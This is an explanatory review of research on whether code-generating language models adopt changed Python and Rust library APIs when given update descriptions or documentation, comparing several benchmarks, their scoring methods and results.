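# Can code-generating language models follow changed library APIs when shown the new documentation?

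## How library changes leave a code model out of date

A code-generating language model writes code in reply to a request in ordinary language, or continues code a person has begun. It learns from a very large collection of text and existing code gathered up to some date. After that date, programmers keep changing the libraries that the code relies on, so a model can write code that would have run a year earlier but now stops with an error.

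The software in question consists mostly of libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that other programs can load and use. In Python, a popular programming language, NumPy does calculations on lists and tables of numbers, SciPy adds methods for science and engineering, and seaborn draws statistical charts. A library consists largely of functions, which are named pieces of code that each do one job. A program calls a function by giving its name and, in brackets, the details of the job. A library may also offer classes, which are templates for kinds of object, such as a table, that come with their own functions. A library's application programming interface, or API, is the set of functions and classes it offers to other programs, with the rules for calling them. Researchers also use "API" for a single function, so "a removed API" usually means one removed function.

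A function's signature sets out its name, its parameters and their default values. This is a shortened signature from the reference pages of seaborn, for a function that draws violin plots, charts whose shapes are wider where more of the data lies:

```
seaborn.violinplot(data=None, x=None, y=None, width=0.8, bw_method='scott', bw_adjust=1, ...)
```

Each word before an equals sign is a parameter, a setting the caller can set. The value after it is the default, which applies when the caller leaves the parameter out, so a call that doesn't specify a width uses 0.8.

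Libraries come out in numbered versions, and a program runs on whichever version its user has installed. A jump in the first number usually means larger changes. NumPy 2.0.0, the library's first such jump since 2006, cut the number of objects in its main namespace by about a tenth. Version 2.5.0, released on June 21, 2026 (*pypi numpy 2.5.0*, 2026), removed more old functions and deprecated about a dozen other features.

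A model's training cutoff is the date its training data ends, and the model can't have learned from that data about anything that happened later. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives October 2023 as the cutoff of GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI. NumPy 2.0.0 came out eight months after that. Newer models have later cutoffs, but training data that ends in spring 2026 still predates NumPy 2.5.0.

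### Deprecation, modification and addition

Ashik and colleagues sort library changes into deprecations, modifications and additions.

Deprecation means that developers retire a function in favour of another. They usually mark it as deprecated first, when it still works but they advise against using it, and remove it some releases later. For example, NumPy's developers deprecated `row_stack` in version 2.0 and removed it in 2.5.0, where users have to call `vstack` instead. The research literature counts both stages as deprecation.

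SciPy's developers also removed `scipy.histogram`, which sorted numbers into ranges and counted how many fell in each, in version 1.12.0. It was NumPy's function under a SciPy name, and they asked users to call `numpy.histogram` directly. They left the removal out of the original 1.12.0 release notes and later listed it in the notes to SciPy 1.13.0.

The following lines call the function under its old name:

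```python
import scipy

ages = [21, 22, 24, 35, 38, 51]
counts, edges = scipy.histogram(ages, bins=3)
```

With an old SciPy, the last line divides the ages into three equal ranges and finds three people in the lowest, two in the middle and one in the highest. With version 1.12.0 or later the program stops at that line:

```
AttributeError: Module 'scipy' has no attribute 'histogram'
```

The message comes from a general rule in the source code of SciPy, which produces it for any name the library cannot find. The repair is small:

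```python
import numpy

counts, edges = numpy.histogram(ages, bins=3)
```

A modification keeps a function but changes its name, its parameters or the kind of result it returns. For example, until 2023 callers of seaborn's `violinplot` function used one parameter, `bw` (for bandwidth), to control how strongly it smoothed the outline of each shape. `bw` took either the name of a standard rule or a number. In *v0.13.0 (September 2023)*, the developers deprecated `bw` in favour of `bw_method`, which chooses the rule, and `bw_adjust`, which multiplies the resulting smoothing. A caller who wants one and a half times the usual smoothing now writes `bw_adjust=1.5`.

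*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) is a set of programming problems that each name the library version to use. One problem asked for a violin plot in seaborn 0.13.0 with the bandwidth scaled to 1.5, and GPT-4o mini wrote `bw=1.5`, using a deprecated parameter. Seaborn 0.13.0 still accepts `bw`, so the error came from a check that Misra and colleagues had written to catch the old parameter. That version came out a month before the model's cutoff, so the training data may have included the new parameters, but programmers had had little time to publish code that used them.

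Some library updates add new functions. NumPy 2.0.0, for example, added `numpy.unique_values`, which returns the distinct values in a list (1 and 2 for the list 1, 1, 2). NumPy already had `numpy.unique` for this, which can also return extra information, such as how often each value occurs, depending on its settings. The new function is one of four narrower ones that each return a fixed number of outputs, added partly to match a standard that several libraries share. A model with a 2023 cutoff was trained on many examples of `numpy.unique` but on no code written for the released `numpy.unique_values`.

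Not every outdated call fails as visibly as the SciPy one. NumPy's developers acknowledge in the release notes for version 2.0.0 that some behaviour changed without an error message. For instance, the text `"0"` used to count as false when converted to a true-or-false value, but now counts as true because only empty text is false. Even `numpy.unique_values` has changed since it was introduced. According to NumPy's reference page, it no longer sorts its results from version 2.3 onwards, so a program that relied on the order keeps running but may produce something different.

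### What models write when nobody mentions the change

A model's stored knowledge, which papers call parametric knowledge, is what it learned in training. This knowledge is held in a very large set of numbers that stay fixed once training is over. The model writes code a fragment at a time, each time picking a fragment that is likely given the text so far. If the training data contained many programs that used `scipy.histogram` and few that warned against it, the old name remains a likely continuation even after SciPy's developers change the library.

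Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, measured how often this happens. They collected 145 pairs of a deprecated function and its replacement from eight Python libraries, then searched public code for functions that used one or the other. They cut off each function they found just before the line with the call, which gave 28,125 prompts, 9,022 from code that used the old function and 19,103 from code that used the new one. They then had seven models write what came next. No prompt mentioned that anything had changed.

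Wang and colleagues found that 25 to 38 percent of the completions that called either a deprecated function or its replacement used the deprecated one. Most completions called neither function, often because many other continuations were reasonable, and the rate excludes them. The table gives the study's figures in percent.

| Model | Completions that used the old or the new function | Of these, old function: all prompts | Old function: prompts from outdated code | Old function: prompts from up-to-date code |
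|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350m | 11.0 | 24.9 | 77.7 | 9.0 |
| CodeGen-2b | 18.8 | 32.6 | 89.6 | 11.3 |
| CodeGen-6b | 22.7 | 34.2 | 90.0 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-1.3b | 11.0 | 27.2 | 69.7 | 11.6 |
| StarCoder2-3b | 9.3 | 34.4 | 79.4 | 17.0 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 23.4 | 34.2 | 86.9 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.2 | 37.4 | 85.7 | 17.8 |

Multiplying the first two columns shows that between 3 and 8 percent of all completions contained a deprecated call. The overall rate of 25 to 38 percent also depends on the mix of prompts, about a third of which came from outdated code. The models used the old function 70 to 90 percent of the time after code that already used it, and 9 to 18 percent of the time after up-to-date code. The old call is not always a mistake after outdated code, since a project that still runs on an old version of a library may need it. The 9 to 18 percent is more worrying because the surrounding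 code was already up to date.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the many old calls in the public code that models learn from, and to the lack of any information about the deprecation when the model writes code. They tested part of this explanation on the six open models by calculating how probable each model made the old and new names for each prompt. The old name was significantly more probable after outdated code, and the new name after up-to-date code. So the models had learned both names, and the surrounding code affected which one they favored.

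A model cannot use the surrounding code to choose between an old call and its replacement when that code looks the same for both. PyTorch, a machine learning library, has had three names for one calculation. Its developers replaced `torch.gels` with `torch.lstsq` in August 2019, and `torch.lstsq` with `torch.linalg.lstsq` in June 2021. The second change was one of many that moved a function to another part of the library without changing how it is used, so the code around the old and new calls looks the same. The models used the deprecated function in roughly 50 to 70 percent of relevant completions for PyTorch, compared with about 20 percent or less for NumPy and scikit-learn. Across all eight libraries, the link between similar surrounding code and deprecated calls is weaker than this comparison suggests. Seaborn had the least similar surrounding code, but its rates still reached 20 to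 60 percent.

These seven models date from 2022 to early 2024, and several generations have followed, so the percentages describe older models. The two causes apply to every generation, though a newer model may have learned from more recent code.

### When the prompt contradicts the training

An obvious remedy is to put the missing information in the prompt, the text given to the model, such as a sentence about the change or the new function's reference page. The prompt (the "context") then contradicts the model's stored knowledge (its "memory"), which researchers call a context-memory conflict.

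A model's design does not guarantee that it will follow the prompt when the prompt conflicts with what it learned in training. The prompt makes some continuations more likely but does not erase the stored knowledge, and both influence every fragment the model writes. Ashik and colleagues summarise earlier research on such conflicts as showing that clearly structured information in the prompt can strongly steer a model's answers even against its stored knowledge, but that models often fail to suppress that knowledge completely, even under explicit instruction, and perform better when the two sources agree.

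The conflict also depends on the kind of change. The call the model has stored for `scipy.histogram` no longer works, so the new documentation directly contradicts it. For `violinplot`, only one stored setting is out of date. An addition such as `numpy.unique_values` contradicts nothing the model has stored, but it is closely related to the very familiar `numpy.unique`.

GPT-4o mini got that last case wrong. Ashik and colleagues asked it for an example of `numpy.unique_values` and supplied the documentation, along with instructions to reason first and check the result afterwards. The model called `numpy.unique` instead and stored the output in a variable named `unique_values`. The code does find the distinct values, so a user might not notice that it doesn't use the requested function. Ashik and colleagues conclude that models tend to fall back on stored knowledge when a new function closely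 resembles an old one in name or purpose. One example cannot show whether that is the cause, since the model may have treated the new name as a description of the task.

Wang and colleagues had already tried instructing the model to rewrite the line with the replacement when a completion contained a deprecated call. They judged the results neither effective nor accurate enough. It worked better to put the new name into the code themselves and let the model write only the rest of the call, which repaired more than 85 percent of the deprecated calls in every open model.

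Misra and colleagues gave their models only the library's version number. The strongest commercial models they tested, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 48 to 51 percent of the 328 problems when they answered directly. Most of the versions were old enough to be in the training data, so the models had to recall which rules belonged to which version. Some failures may also come from ordinary programming mistakes unrelated to versions.

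If a prompt gives only a library's version number, the model has to work out what changed. A prompt can instead state the change and include the documentation, so the model doesn't have to recall anything. Ashik and colleagues tested whether 11 models write correct code under those conditions, using 270 real library changes.

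## How studies test whether a model follows a change

Ashik and colleagues took their 270 changes from release notes, the lists of changes that developers publish with each new version of a library. They used only versions released after December 2023, later than the training cutoffs of the models they planned to test, so the prompt should be a model's only source of information about a change.

### From release notes to test questions

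Release notes mix API changes with bug fixes and other news. Ashik and colleagues extracted the API changes with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model newer than any of the 11 they tested. GPT-5 mini sorted the changes into deprecations, modifications and additions, and recorded the library, version, function name and a short description for each.

They then collected the official reference page for each function, with its signature, parameters, return type, notes and usage examples, and dropped any change without one. They kept a deprecation only if the developers recommended a replacement, and collected the replacement's page too. Two authors independently checked every entry. They removed those that GPT-5 mini had misclassified or that had incomplete documentation, and settled disagreements by discussion. That left 45 deprecations, 128 modifications and 97 additions.

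For each change, the models had to write a short, complete code example showing how to use the changed function, or its replacement if the function was deprecated. Because the prompt names the function to use, this is easier than noticing, halfway through a larger program, that a familiar function now works differently.

They wrote four versions of each prompt:

1. The update description alone, a sentence or two about what changed. For `scipy.histogram`, it mentioned the removal and the replacement.
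2. The description and the documentation.
3. The description and the documentation, with an instruction to reason in words before writing the code (chain-of-thought prompting).
4. The same as version 3, with a further instruction to check the code against a list of likely mistakes and correct it (self-reflection). The model does this without running the code.

Ten of the 11 models are open, meaning anyone can download them. DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama are families of models trained mainly on code, and the study includes three sizes of each. It also includes four sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a family trained to reason at length before answering. The open models range from 1.3 to 34 billion weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The eleventh model is GPT-4o mini, whose size OpenAI has not published. Each model answered each prompt once, for a total of 11,880 answers.

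### Adoption rate, executable rate and end-to-end rate

Ashik and colleagues scored the answers in two stages. The adoption rate shows how many answers use the changed API at least in part, and the executable rate shows how many of those run:

```
adoption rate   = answers that adopt the change at least in part / all answers

executable rate = adopting answers that run without error / adopting answers
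```

After a deprecation, an answer only has to call the replacement to count as adopting the change, even if the parameters are wrong. After a modification, it only has to reflect some part of the change.

GPT-5 mini also judged whether each answer had adopted the change, based on the update description, the documentation and the code. To check it, two of the authors labelled 1,000 randomly chosen answers by hand, and GPT-5 mini agreed with them on 91.4 percent. Its error rate was therefore 8.6 percent, while only about 7 percent of answers failed to adopt the change when the prompt included documentation. Differences of a few points between high adoption rates may come from the judge's errors. Ashik and colleagues don't report whether it was more often too lenient or too strict.

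The executable rate was measured by running each answer that adopted the change in the exact library version that introduced it. Only that library and the packages it needs were installed, so that nothing else could interfere. A correct answer could therefore fail if, for example, it also used a charting library that wasn't installed.

They left out the other answers because code that ignores the change can still run, for instance by calling some unrelated function. But this means that the executable rate alone can't show how often a user gets working code that follows the change. That takes the end-to-end rate, the share of all answers that both adopt the change and run:

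```
end-to-end rate = adopting answers that run without error / all answers
                = adoption rate × executable rate
```

Ashik and colleagues don't report this rate, but their counts are enough to calculate it. These are the figures for CodeLlama-13B, the middle-sized CodeLlama model, on the 45 deprecations:

| Prompt | Adopt the change | Adopt and run | Adoption rate | Executable rate | End-to-end rate |
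|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description alone | 7 of 45 | 1 | 15.6% | 14.3% | 2.2% |
| Description and documentation | 40 of 45 | 26 | 88.9% | 65.0% | 57.8% |

The two executable rates cover different sets of answers, one of 7 and the other of 40. Both end-to-end rates cover all 45 answers, so readers can compare them directly.

Two models can rank differently depending on which rate is used. Given only the description, the largest DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen model adopted 31 of the 45 deprecations and wrote 21 examples that ran, while GPT-4o mini adopted 40 and wrote 25 that ran. The DeepSeek model had the higher executable rate, 68 percent of adopted deprecations against 63, but GPT-4o mini had the higher end-to-end rate, 56 percent of all 45 against 47.

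For a few combinations of model and prompt, the published counts do not match. With the documentation, CodeLlama-34B adopted 92.2 percent of the 128 modifications, or 118, but the executable rate for the same condition covers only 101 answers. Ashik and colleagues do not explain what happened to the other 17. Of all 128 answers, 64 ran, so the end-to-end rate is 50 percent, while multiplying the two published rates gives 58 percent. The lower figure is safer because it doesn't assume that the missing answers would have run as often as the others.

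### What running without error leaves open

Ashik and colleagues treat a successful run as the sign that an answer uses the API fully and correctly. But a program can run to the end and still be wrong. The following answer to the `scipy.histogram` deprecation would count as a success:

```python
import numpy

ages = [21, 22, 24, 35, 38, 51]
edges, counts = numpy.histogram(ages, bins=3)
print(counts)
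```

The code calls the recommended replacement and runs, but it swaps the two return values. `numpy.histogram` returns the counts first and the edges of the ranges second, so the program prints the edges (21, 31, 41 and 51) instead of the counts the user expects (3, 2 and 1).

Python also doesn't check most calls inside a function until the function runs. An answer that puts a faulty call in a function it never uses therefore runs without error.

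A successful run is even weaker evidence that a model followed a modification, because the old way of calling a function often still works for a few versions, as with seaborn's `bw` parameter. If the judge wrongly counts an outdated call as following the change, running the code won't reveal the mistake.

### Tests that old or faulty code cannot pass

Most other benchmarks use unit tests, which run the model's code on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. These tests would catch the swapped histogram, but they don't show whether a model followed a change, because a problem can often be solved correctly without the new feature.

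*CodeUpdateArena* (Liu, Pandit and colleagues, 2024) introduced a score called UPass to test whether a model's code follows a change to a function. An answer has to pass all the tests when run with the new version of the function and fail at least one when run with the old version. If it passes with both, it can't have depended on the change.

One of their problems uses an invented change to `math.pow`, which raises a number to a power. They gave the function a new parameter, `inverse`, that makes it return one divided by the usual result. The problem asks for the present value of a future payment, which is 1/(1 + r)ⁿ for an interest rate r and n periods. Both of these lines calculate it correctly:

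```python
math.pow(1 + r, n, inverse=True)
1 / math.pow(1 + r, n)
```

The first line raises an error with the old `math.pow` because that version has no `inverse` parameter, so the answer earns UPass. The second line works with either version, so it passes the ordinary tests but doesn't earn UPass.

When the prompt didn't mention the changes, GPT-4 solved 54 percent of the problems on its first attempt as measured by the ordinary tests, and 2.7 percent as measured by UPass.

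UPass also depends on how the tests get the expected result. In the first version of the benchmark, many tests calculated it by calling the changed function. Those tests failed with the old function regardless of the answer, so answers that ignored the change could earn UPass. Without any information, GPT-4 scored 22.7 percent under these tests and 2.7 percent after Liu, Pandit and colleagues replaced the calls with fixed values.

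Liu, Pandit and colleagues had GPT-4 invent all the changes, because information about any real change would probably end up in the training data of later models. For each change, GPT-4 first wrote a description, a signature and documentation, then tests, then working code. After filtering, 161 changes to 54 functions remained, with 670 problems. Invented changes also make it easier to apply UPass, which requires an answer to work with the new version of a function and fail with the old one, since the two versions differ in just one respect. Two real releases of a library usually differ in many ways, so an answer could fail in the older one for an unrelated reason. Liu, Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that invented changes are less realistic. The benchmark also has no deprecations.

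Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, used real functions and recorded how each answer calls them. They installed two releases of each library, the last one before December 2023 and a recent one, and used a program to list the functions that were new or had a changed signature. Each problem gives the model a program with a gap and describes what the missing code should do without naming the function. Each problem also has a reference solution, which the model does not see.

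When an answer runs, a monitor records each call to the function in question. The answer has to call the function, and its calls have to match those in the reference solution. Where possible, the monitor compares what the function returned, including its type, shape and values. It could do this for 45 percent of the problems that reached this stage of checking. For another 42 percent it compared the arguments passed to the function, and for the remaining 13 percent it could only check that the answer called the function.

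This would expose a wrong number of ranges in the histogram example, but not the swapped names, because the program swaps them after the function has returned the right values. Liu, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't prove the whole program correct and may reject valid uses of a function that differ from the reference.

They also chose the problems separately for each model. The model first tried each problem three times without any information about the function, and they kept only the problems it failed all three times. From those, they kept the ones GPT-5 mini could solve with full information. For their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, that left 1,670 problems on 856 functions. This filter makes it likely that the model needs the documentation, but it also pushes scores without documentation close to zero, so those scores don't measure how often a model would solve unfiltered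 problems on its own.

Misra and colleagues wrote the 328 problems in GitChameleon 2.0 by hand, which took more than 350 hours. An answer succeeds if it passes a set of hidden tests. Each problem also has a shorter visible test, and the researchers can show its error message to the model when asking it to repair its code. The hidden tests would catch the swapped histogram, and some specifically check for outdated usage, like the one for seaborn's `bw`.

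Misra and colleagues also report an API hit rate, the share of answers that call every function in the reference solution. A correct answer can leave out some of those functions, so they use the hidden tests for the main score.

### Six benchmarks side by side

*RustEvo²* (Liang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 588 API changes in Rust, a programming language with a new release about every six weeks. A third of these changes alter what a function does while its signature stays the same. Ashik and colleagues have no category for such changes, and checking that code runs would rarely reveal that a model had missed one. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, wrote the problems, the reference solutions and the tests. Liang and colleagues point out that code using a deprecated function may still pass ordinary tests, so they also analyse the code itself and report how often an answer uses the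 right API.

In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know a library's API as it was in a particular version. They traced every public function of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy through 29 versions and built about 124,000 questions from the results. In some, the model fills in a missing call in real code. In others, it names a function from a description or writes out its signature from memory. They scored answers by comparing the names and parameters with the correct ones, without running the code. This makes it practical to score so many questions, but an answer that calls a different, equally suitable function counts as wrong.

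| Study | Source of the changes | What the model is told | How answers are scored | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashik and colleagues | 270 real changes from release notes, Python | Description of the change, with or without documentation | A model judges adoption, then the code has to run | 11, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini |
| Liu and colleagues, CodeUpdateArena | 161 invented changes, Python | Documentation of the change, or nothing in the prompt | UPass: tests pass with the new function and fail with the old | 5, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
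| Liu and colleagues, NovelAPIBench | Real functions that were new or had a changed signature, Python | Selected parts of the documentation, examples or source code | Code runs, and its calls match the reference solution | 6 open models with 7 to 32 billion weights |
| Misra and colleagues, GitChameleon 2.0 | Real changes from 2014 to 2023, Python | Library version, plus documentation in some experiments | Hidden tests | Many, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
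| Liang and colleagues, RustEvo² | 588 real changes, Rust | Information about the API, left out in some experiments | Tests, plus a check that the code uses the right API | 10, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o |
| Cipollone and colleagues, LibEvoBench | Real version histories of three Python libraries | Code, a description, the version or the function's name, but never the signature | Names and parameters match the correct ones | 13, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

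The scores are not comparable across rows because the tasks differ. Ashik and colleagues name the function and ask for any example that uses it, so a model with the documentation could do well by copying an example from the reference page. In NovelAPIBench and RustEvo², the model has to solve a particular problem whose description doesn't name the function.

### Weak points of the central study

Ashik and colleagues are inconsistent about which eight libraries they used. Their text lists TensorFlow, a machine learning library, but their table of collected changes omits it and includes Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, with version numbers and 20 changes. The table is more likely to be right because its counts add up to 270.

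All eight are Python libraries for scientific computing, data analysis or machine learning. Of the 270 changes, 118 are in SciPy and only one is in PyTorch. SciPy and NumPy, which are closely related, account for 36 of the 45 deprecations, so the results for deprecations mostly reflect those two libraries. With only 45 deprecations, a single answer changes a model's end-to-end rate on them by 2.2 percentage points.

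The study has no control group of unchanged functions. Models make ordinary programming mistakes with familiar functions too, so some of the failures probably had other causes than the library changes. Testing the same models on unchanged functions, with the documentation in the prompt, would have shown how many.

For Rust, Liang and colleagues compared models' results on 50 problems about changed functions with their results on problems about 50 functions that had not changed since before 2023. The models got the same kind of information for both sets. They solved 55 percent of the problems on changed functions and 72 percent of those on unchanged ones. The gap of about 17 points may not come only from the changes, because the unchanged functions were also older and the training data probably contained more code that used them.

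Ashik and colleagues also included at least the update description in every prompt, so their study can show what documentation adds to a description but not how much the description itself helps.

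## A description of the change compared with full documentation

An update description such as the one for `scipy.histogram` names the replacement but doesn't give its parameters or the order of its return values, so a model unfamiliar with the replacement may get them wrong. The reference page gives both, usually with worked examples. Ashik and colleagues tested all 11 models on all 270 changes, once with the description and once with the documentation, which gives 2,970 answers for each kind of prompt.

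| Measure | Description alone | Description and documentation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate (published average) | 74.64% | 92.87% | 18.2 |
| Executable rate (published average) | 42.55% | 66.36% | 23.8 |
| End-to-end rate (calculated from the counts) | 33.7% (1,001 answers) | 57.6% (1,712 answers) | 23.9 |

Ashik and colleagues report the first two gains as 24.42 and 55.96 percent. These are relative gains, so they look larger than the differences in the table.

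The last row isn't in the study and comes from adding up the answers that ran for every combination of model and kind of change. One count is missing, for CodeLlama-7B on deprecations with the description alone, but it must be one, because the published rate is 11.11 percent of nine adopting answers. Multiplying the two published averages would give 32 and 62 percent instead, mainly because those averages weight the three kinds of change equally, although nearly half of the changes are modifications. The counts also leave out about 50 answers that adopted the change with the documentation in the prompt. If all of them had run, the rate with documentation would be 59 percent.

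Compared with a description of the change, full documentation helped mostly by making the calls correct. Adoption rose from about 78 to 92 percent of all answers, and the share of adopting answers that ran rose from about 43 to 63 percent. With the description, 34 percent of all answers both adopted the change and ran. That figure would have risen to about 40 percent if only adoption had improved, and to about 49 percent if only the share of adopting answers that ran had improved. So the description was often enough for a model to pick the right function, but much less often enough for it to use the function correctly.

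Adding the documentation increased the number of running answers in 31 of the 33 combinations of model and kind of change. Both exceptions concern modifications. GPT-4o mini wrote 94 running answers out of 128 with the description alone and 87 with the documentation added, although it adopted slightly more of the changes with the documentation (124 against 121). Each prompt got only one answer, so a gap of seven out of 128 could easily be chance. The gap still suggests that the reference page added little useful information for this model, because the description already covers what a modification changed and the rest of the function is familiar.

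CodeLlama-13B fell much further, from 44 running answers to 17, even though it adopted more of the changes than before. The drop is too large to be due to chance. The smaller and larger CodeLlama models both improved on the same prompts, so the cause was probably specific to this model, perhaps the way it laid out its answers. Ashik and colleagues extracted the code from each answer by pattern matching, which can fail when the layout is unusual, but they don't say what went wrong.

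The 24-point gain probably overstates what a programmer would see in ordinary work, since the models could often copy an example from the reference page. Even with the page in the prompt, more than 40 percent of the answers failed.

### What a version number adds

Programmers often have neither a description of the change nor the reference page to hand, but they nearly always know which version of a library they use. Cipollone and colleagues tested whether that helps, using newer models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the task of filling in a missing call in real code. The model saw up to 3,000 characters of code before the gap and a few lines after it. They then varied what else the prompt contained:

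| Prompt level | Added to the code | What they scored |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Name of the function |
| L1 | A short summary of what the function does | Name of the function |
| L2 | The same summary, and a line with the library and version, such as `torch==2.2` | Name of the function |
| L3 | The function's name and the version, but no summary | Share of the correct parameters |

The summary contains much less than a full reference page. Cipollone and colleagues kept only the opening prose of each function's documentation, up to the first section heading, where parameter lists and examples normally begin. They removed the signature and any mention of a version, replaced the function's name with a placeholder, and capped the text at 600 characters. For `scipy.fft.ifht`, the summary starts "Compute the inverse fast Hankel transform." It contains nothing about what changed between versions.

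This short text raised the share of correct function names by 10 to 20 percentage points for every model. Adding the version number as well made almost no difference. The next table gives the scores on PyTorch functions that changed across the versions tested.

| Model | Summary (L1) | Summary and version number (L2) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 66.6% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.0% | 90.4% |
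| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.2% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.2% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 63.7% | 62.6% |

The margins of error on the scores in the middle column are about 2 to 3.5 points, so none of these differences means much on its own. The models answered without a reasoning phase. When Cipollone and colleagues turned reasoning on for three of them, the version number added 1.7 to 2.8 points.

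Cipollone and colleagues conclude that models lack the knowledge a version number would prompt them to use. Their comparison supports a narrower claim, that there were few errors a version number could correct, because the score at these two levels depends only on the function's name, which rarely depends on the version. With the version number in the prompt, at most 2.5 percent of any model's answers named a function that existed only in some other version. Far more often, the model picked a real function that was wrong for the job or invented one. Accuracy hardly changed between the two levels, so adding the version number can't have removed many wrong-version errors either.

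Parameters change more often than names, but every test of parameters included the version number, so there are no results without it to compare against. The version number alone isn't enough, though. When the models were given a function's name and version and asked to write its signature from memory, 6.3 percent of the parameters GPT-5.5 wrote for changed PyTorch functions came from a different version, as did 11.5 percent of GPT-4.1's.

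### Which parts of the documentation help

The reference pages in the study by Ashik and colleagues came as a whole, so their results can't show which part did the work. Liu, Peng and colleagues split the information about each function in NovelAPIBench into parts and gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B different combinations of them:

- The signature: the function's full name and its parameters, with their types, defaults and short explanations. Half of the functions had three parameters or fewer.
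- Usage examples, up to three for each function. GPT-5 mini wrote them from the documentation, and 88 percent ran successfully. The others needed resources that weren't available, so they only had to pass checks on the code itself.
- Prose on how the function works, typically about 290 words.
- The function's source code, typically 26 lines, without the explanatory text that programmers put inside it.

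These are the results, in percent, on the 1,670 problems, whose descriptions don't name the function:

| Information in the prompt | Problems solved | Answers that contained a call to the function | Solved, among answers with a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 5.7 | 13.5 |
| Prose | 3.2 | 14.0 | 23.2 |
| Function name only | 20.4 | 55.7 | 36.6 |
| Signature | 43.0 | 72.9 | 58.9 |
| Signature and prose | 46.9 | 75.3 | 62.2 |
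| Source code | 50.0 | 80.2 | 62.3 |
| Signature and source code | 58.1 | 85.5 | 68.0 |
| Examples | 67.2 | 88.2 | 76.2 |
| Signature and examples | 69.5 | 89.3 | 77.9 |
| Everything | 71.4 | 89.6 | 79.7 |

Without any information, the model scored 0.8 percent because this was its fourth attempt at problems it had already failed three times. It would have scored low on an unfiltered set too, since it failed 2,145 of the original 2,329 problems three times in a row. It could not know which function the test required, and a program that did the job another way counted as a failure.

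The other filter, which kept only problems that GPT-5 mini could solve with full information, raises the scores. It removes many problems that were badly posed or too hard for reasons unrelated to the function. The scores are therefore useful for comparing parts of the documentation, but they don't predict how often a model would succeed in practice.

Prose alone helped very little, even though a much shorter summary added 10 to 20 points in the tests by Cipollone and colleagues. In those tests, the model only had to name a function it had often seen in training, so a sentence about the function's purpose narrowed the choice. Here the function was unfamiliar and the call had to run. An explanation of how a filter behaves doesn't include the function's name or parameters.

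Giving the model only the function's name raised its score by almost 20 points and cut the share of problems on which it chose the wrong function from 83.1 to 41.9 percent. But without the parameters, 19.4 percent of answers now called the function with arguments it didn't accept. Adding the parameters reduced that to 6.6 percent.

Examples did better than any other single part because they contain both the name and a working call. Source code also gives the name and parameters in its opening line, but the model has to infer from the rest how to use them. Once the prompt had the signature and examples, adding prose and source code raised the score by only 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

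Source code has limits even when the model also gets the signatures. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) studies private company libraries, which a model can't have seen in its original training. It compares models given the specifications and source code of exactly the functions they needed with models that were trained on the library but given no documentation. The models with the documentation scored lower on 12 of 16 measures.

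Hard problems remained harder whichever parts of the documentation were in the prompt. With all the parts included, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 86.0 percent of the easy problems, which needed little more than a direct call, and 44.4 percent of the hard ones, which required building a larger feature around the function. Examples outperformed signatures by 29.8 points on the easy problems but by only 14.2 on the hard ones. An example shows how to call the function, but in a longer program more of the possible mistakes are outside that call.

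### Why a signature matters more after a modification

Adding signatures to examples gave a small overall gain of 2.3 points, but the gain differed between new and modified functions. The benchmark has no deprecated functions. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved.

| Information in the prompt | New functions (1,376 problems) | Modified functions (294 problems) |
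|---|---|---|
| Signature | 39.6 | 58.8 |
| Examples | 68.5 | 61.2 |
| Signature and examples | 69.1 | 71.4 |
| Gain from adding the signature to the examples | 0.7 | 10.2 |

The model has no prior information about a new function, and a working example supplies most of what is missing. When a function has been modified, the model may have already learned its name and the general pattern of the call, but it lacks the detail that changed, and an example can be correct without showing that detail.

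One of the problems concerns a function in diffusers, a library for models that generate images. The function computes numbers that mark the position of each patch in an image. Its developers added a parameter, `output_type`, that sets the format of the result. Without it, the function returns a NumPy array. The problem requires a PyTorch tensor, so the answer has to set the new parameter. An example that leaves the parameter out would still run, but a model that copied it would write code that returns the wrong format. The function's signature lists every parameter, including the new one.

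Seaborn's `violinplot` is a similar case. Most examples of a violin plot don't adjust the smoothing, so their code would be the same before and after the developers replaced the `bw` parameter. A model could copy such an example successfully, then still use `bw` when a user asked for smoother curves.

In all six models that Liu, Peng and colleagues tested, adding the signature to the examples helped more for modified functions than for new ones, by 5.5 to 11.7 points. The modified functions come from a narrow set of libraries, though, and 66 of the 168 are in SciPy.

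The update description gives some of the same information as the signature. It names the part that changed, which may be why GPT-4o mini did so well on modifications with the description alone. Liu, Peng and colleagues didn't include a description of the change among the documentation parts they examined, and no study described here directly compares such a description with a signature.

### When the example is not the answer

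The advantage of examples depends partly on how closely they resemble the task. In NovelAPIBench, GPT-5 mini wrote the problems from the same information the tested model later received, including the examples. In 85.3 percent of the problems, the reference solution sets the same named parameters as at least one of the examples.

Liu, Peng and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 mini write new examples that had not been used to make or filter the problems, and reran the test on the 1,617 problems that had usable ones. The score with examples alone fell from 67.8 to 61.0 percent, still well above the 44.5 percent for signatures and 50.3 percent for source code on the same problems. For modified functions, however, the new examples scored 8.0 points below signatures, and adding the signature to the examples raised the score by 15.0 points.

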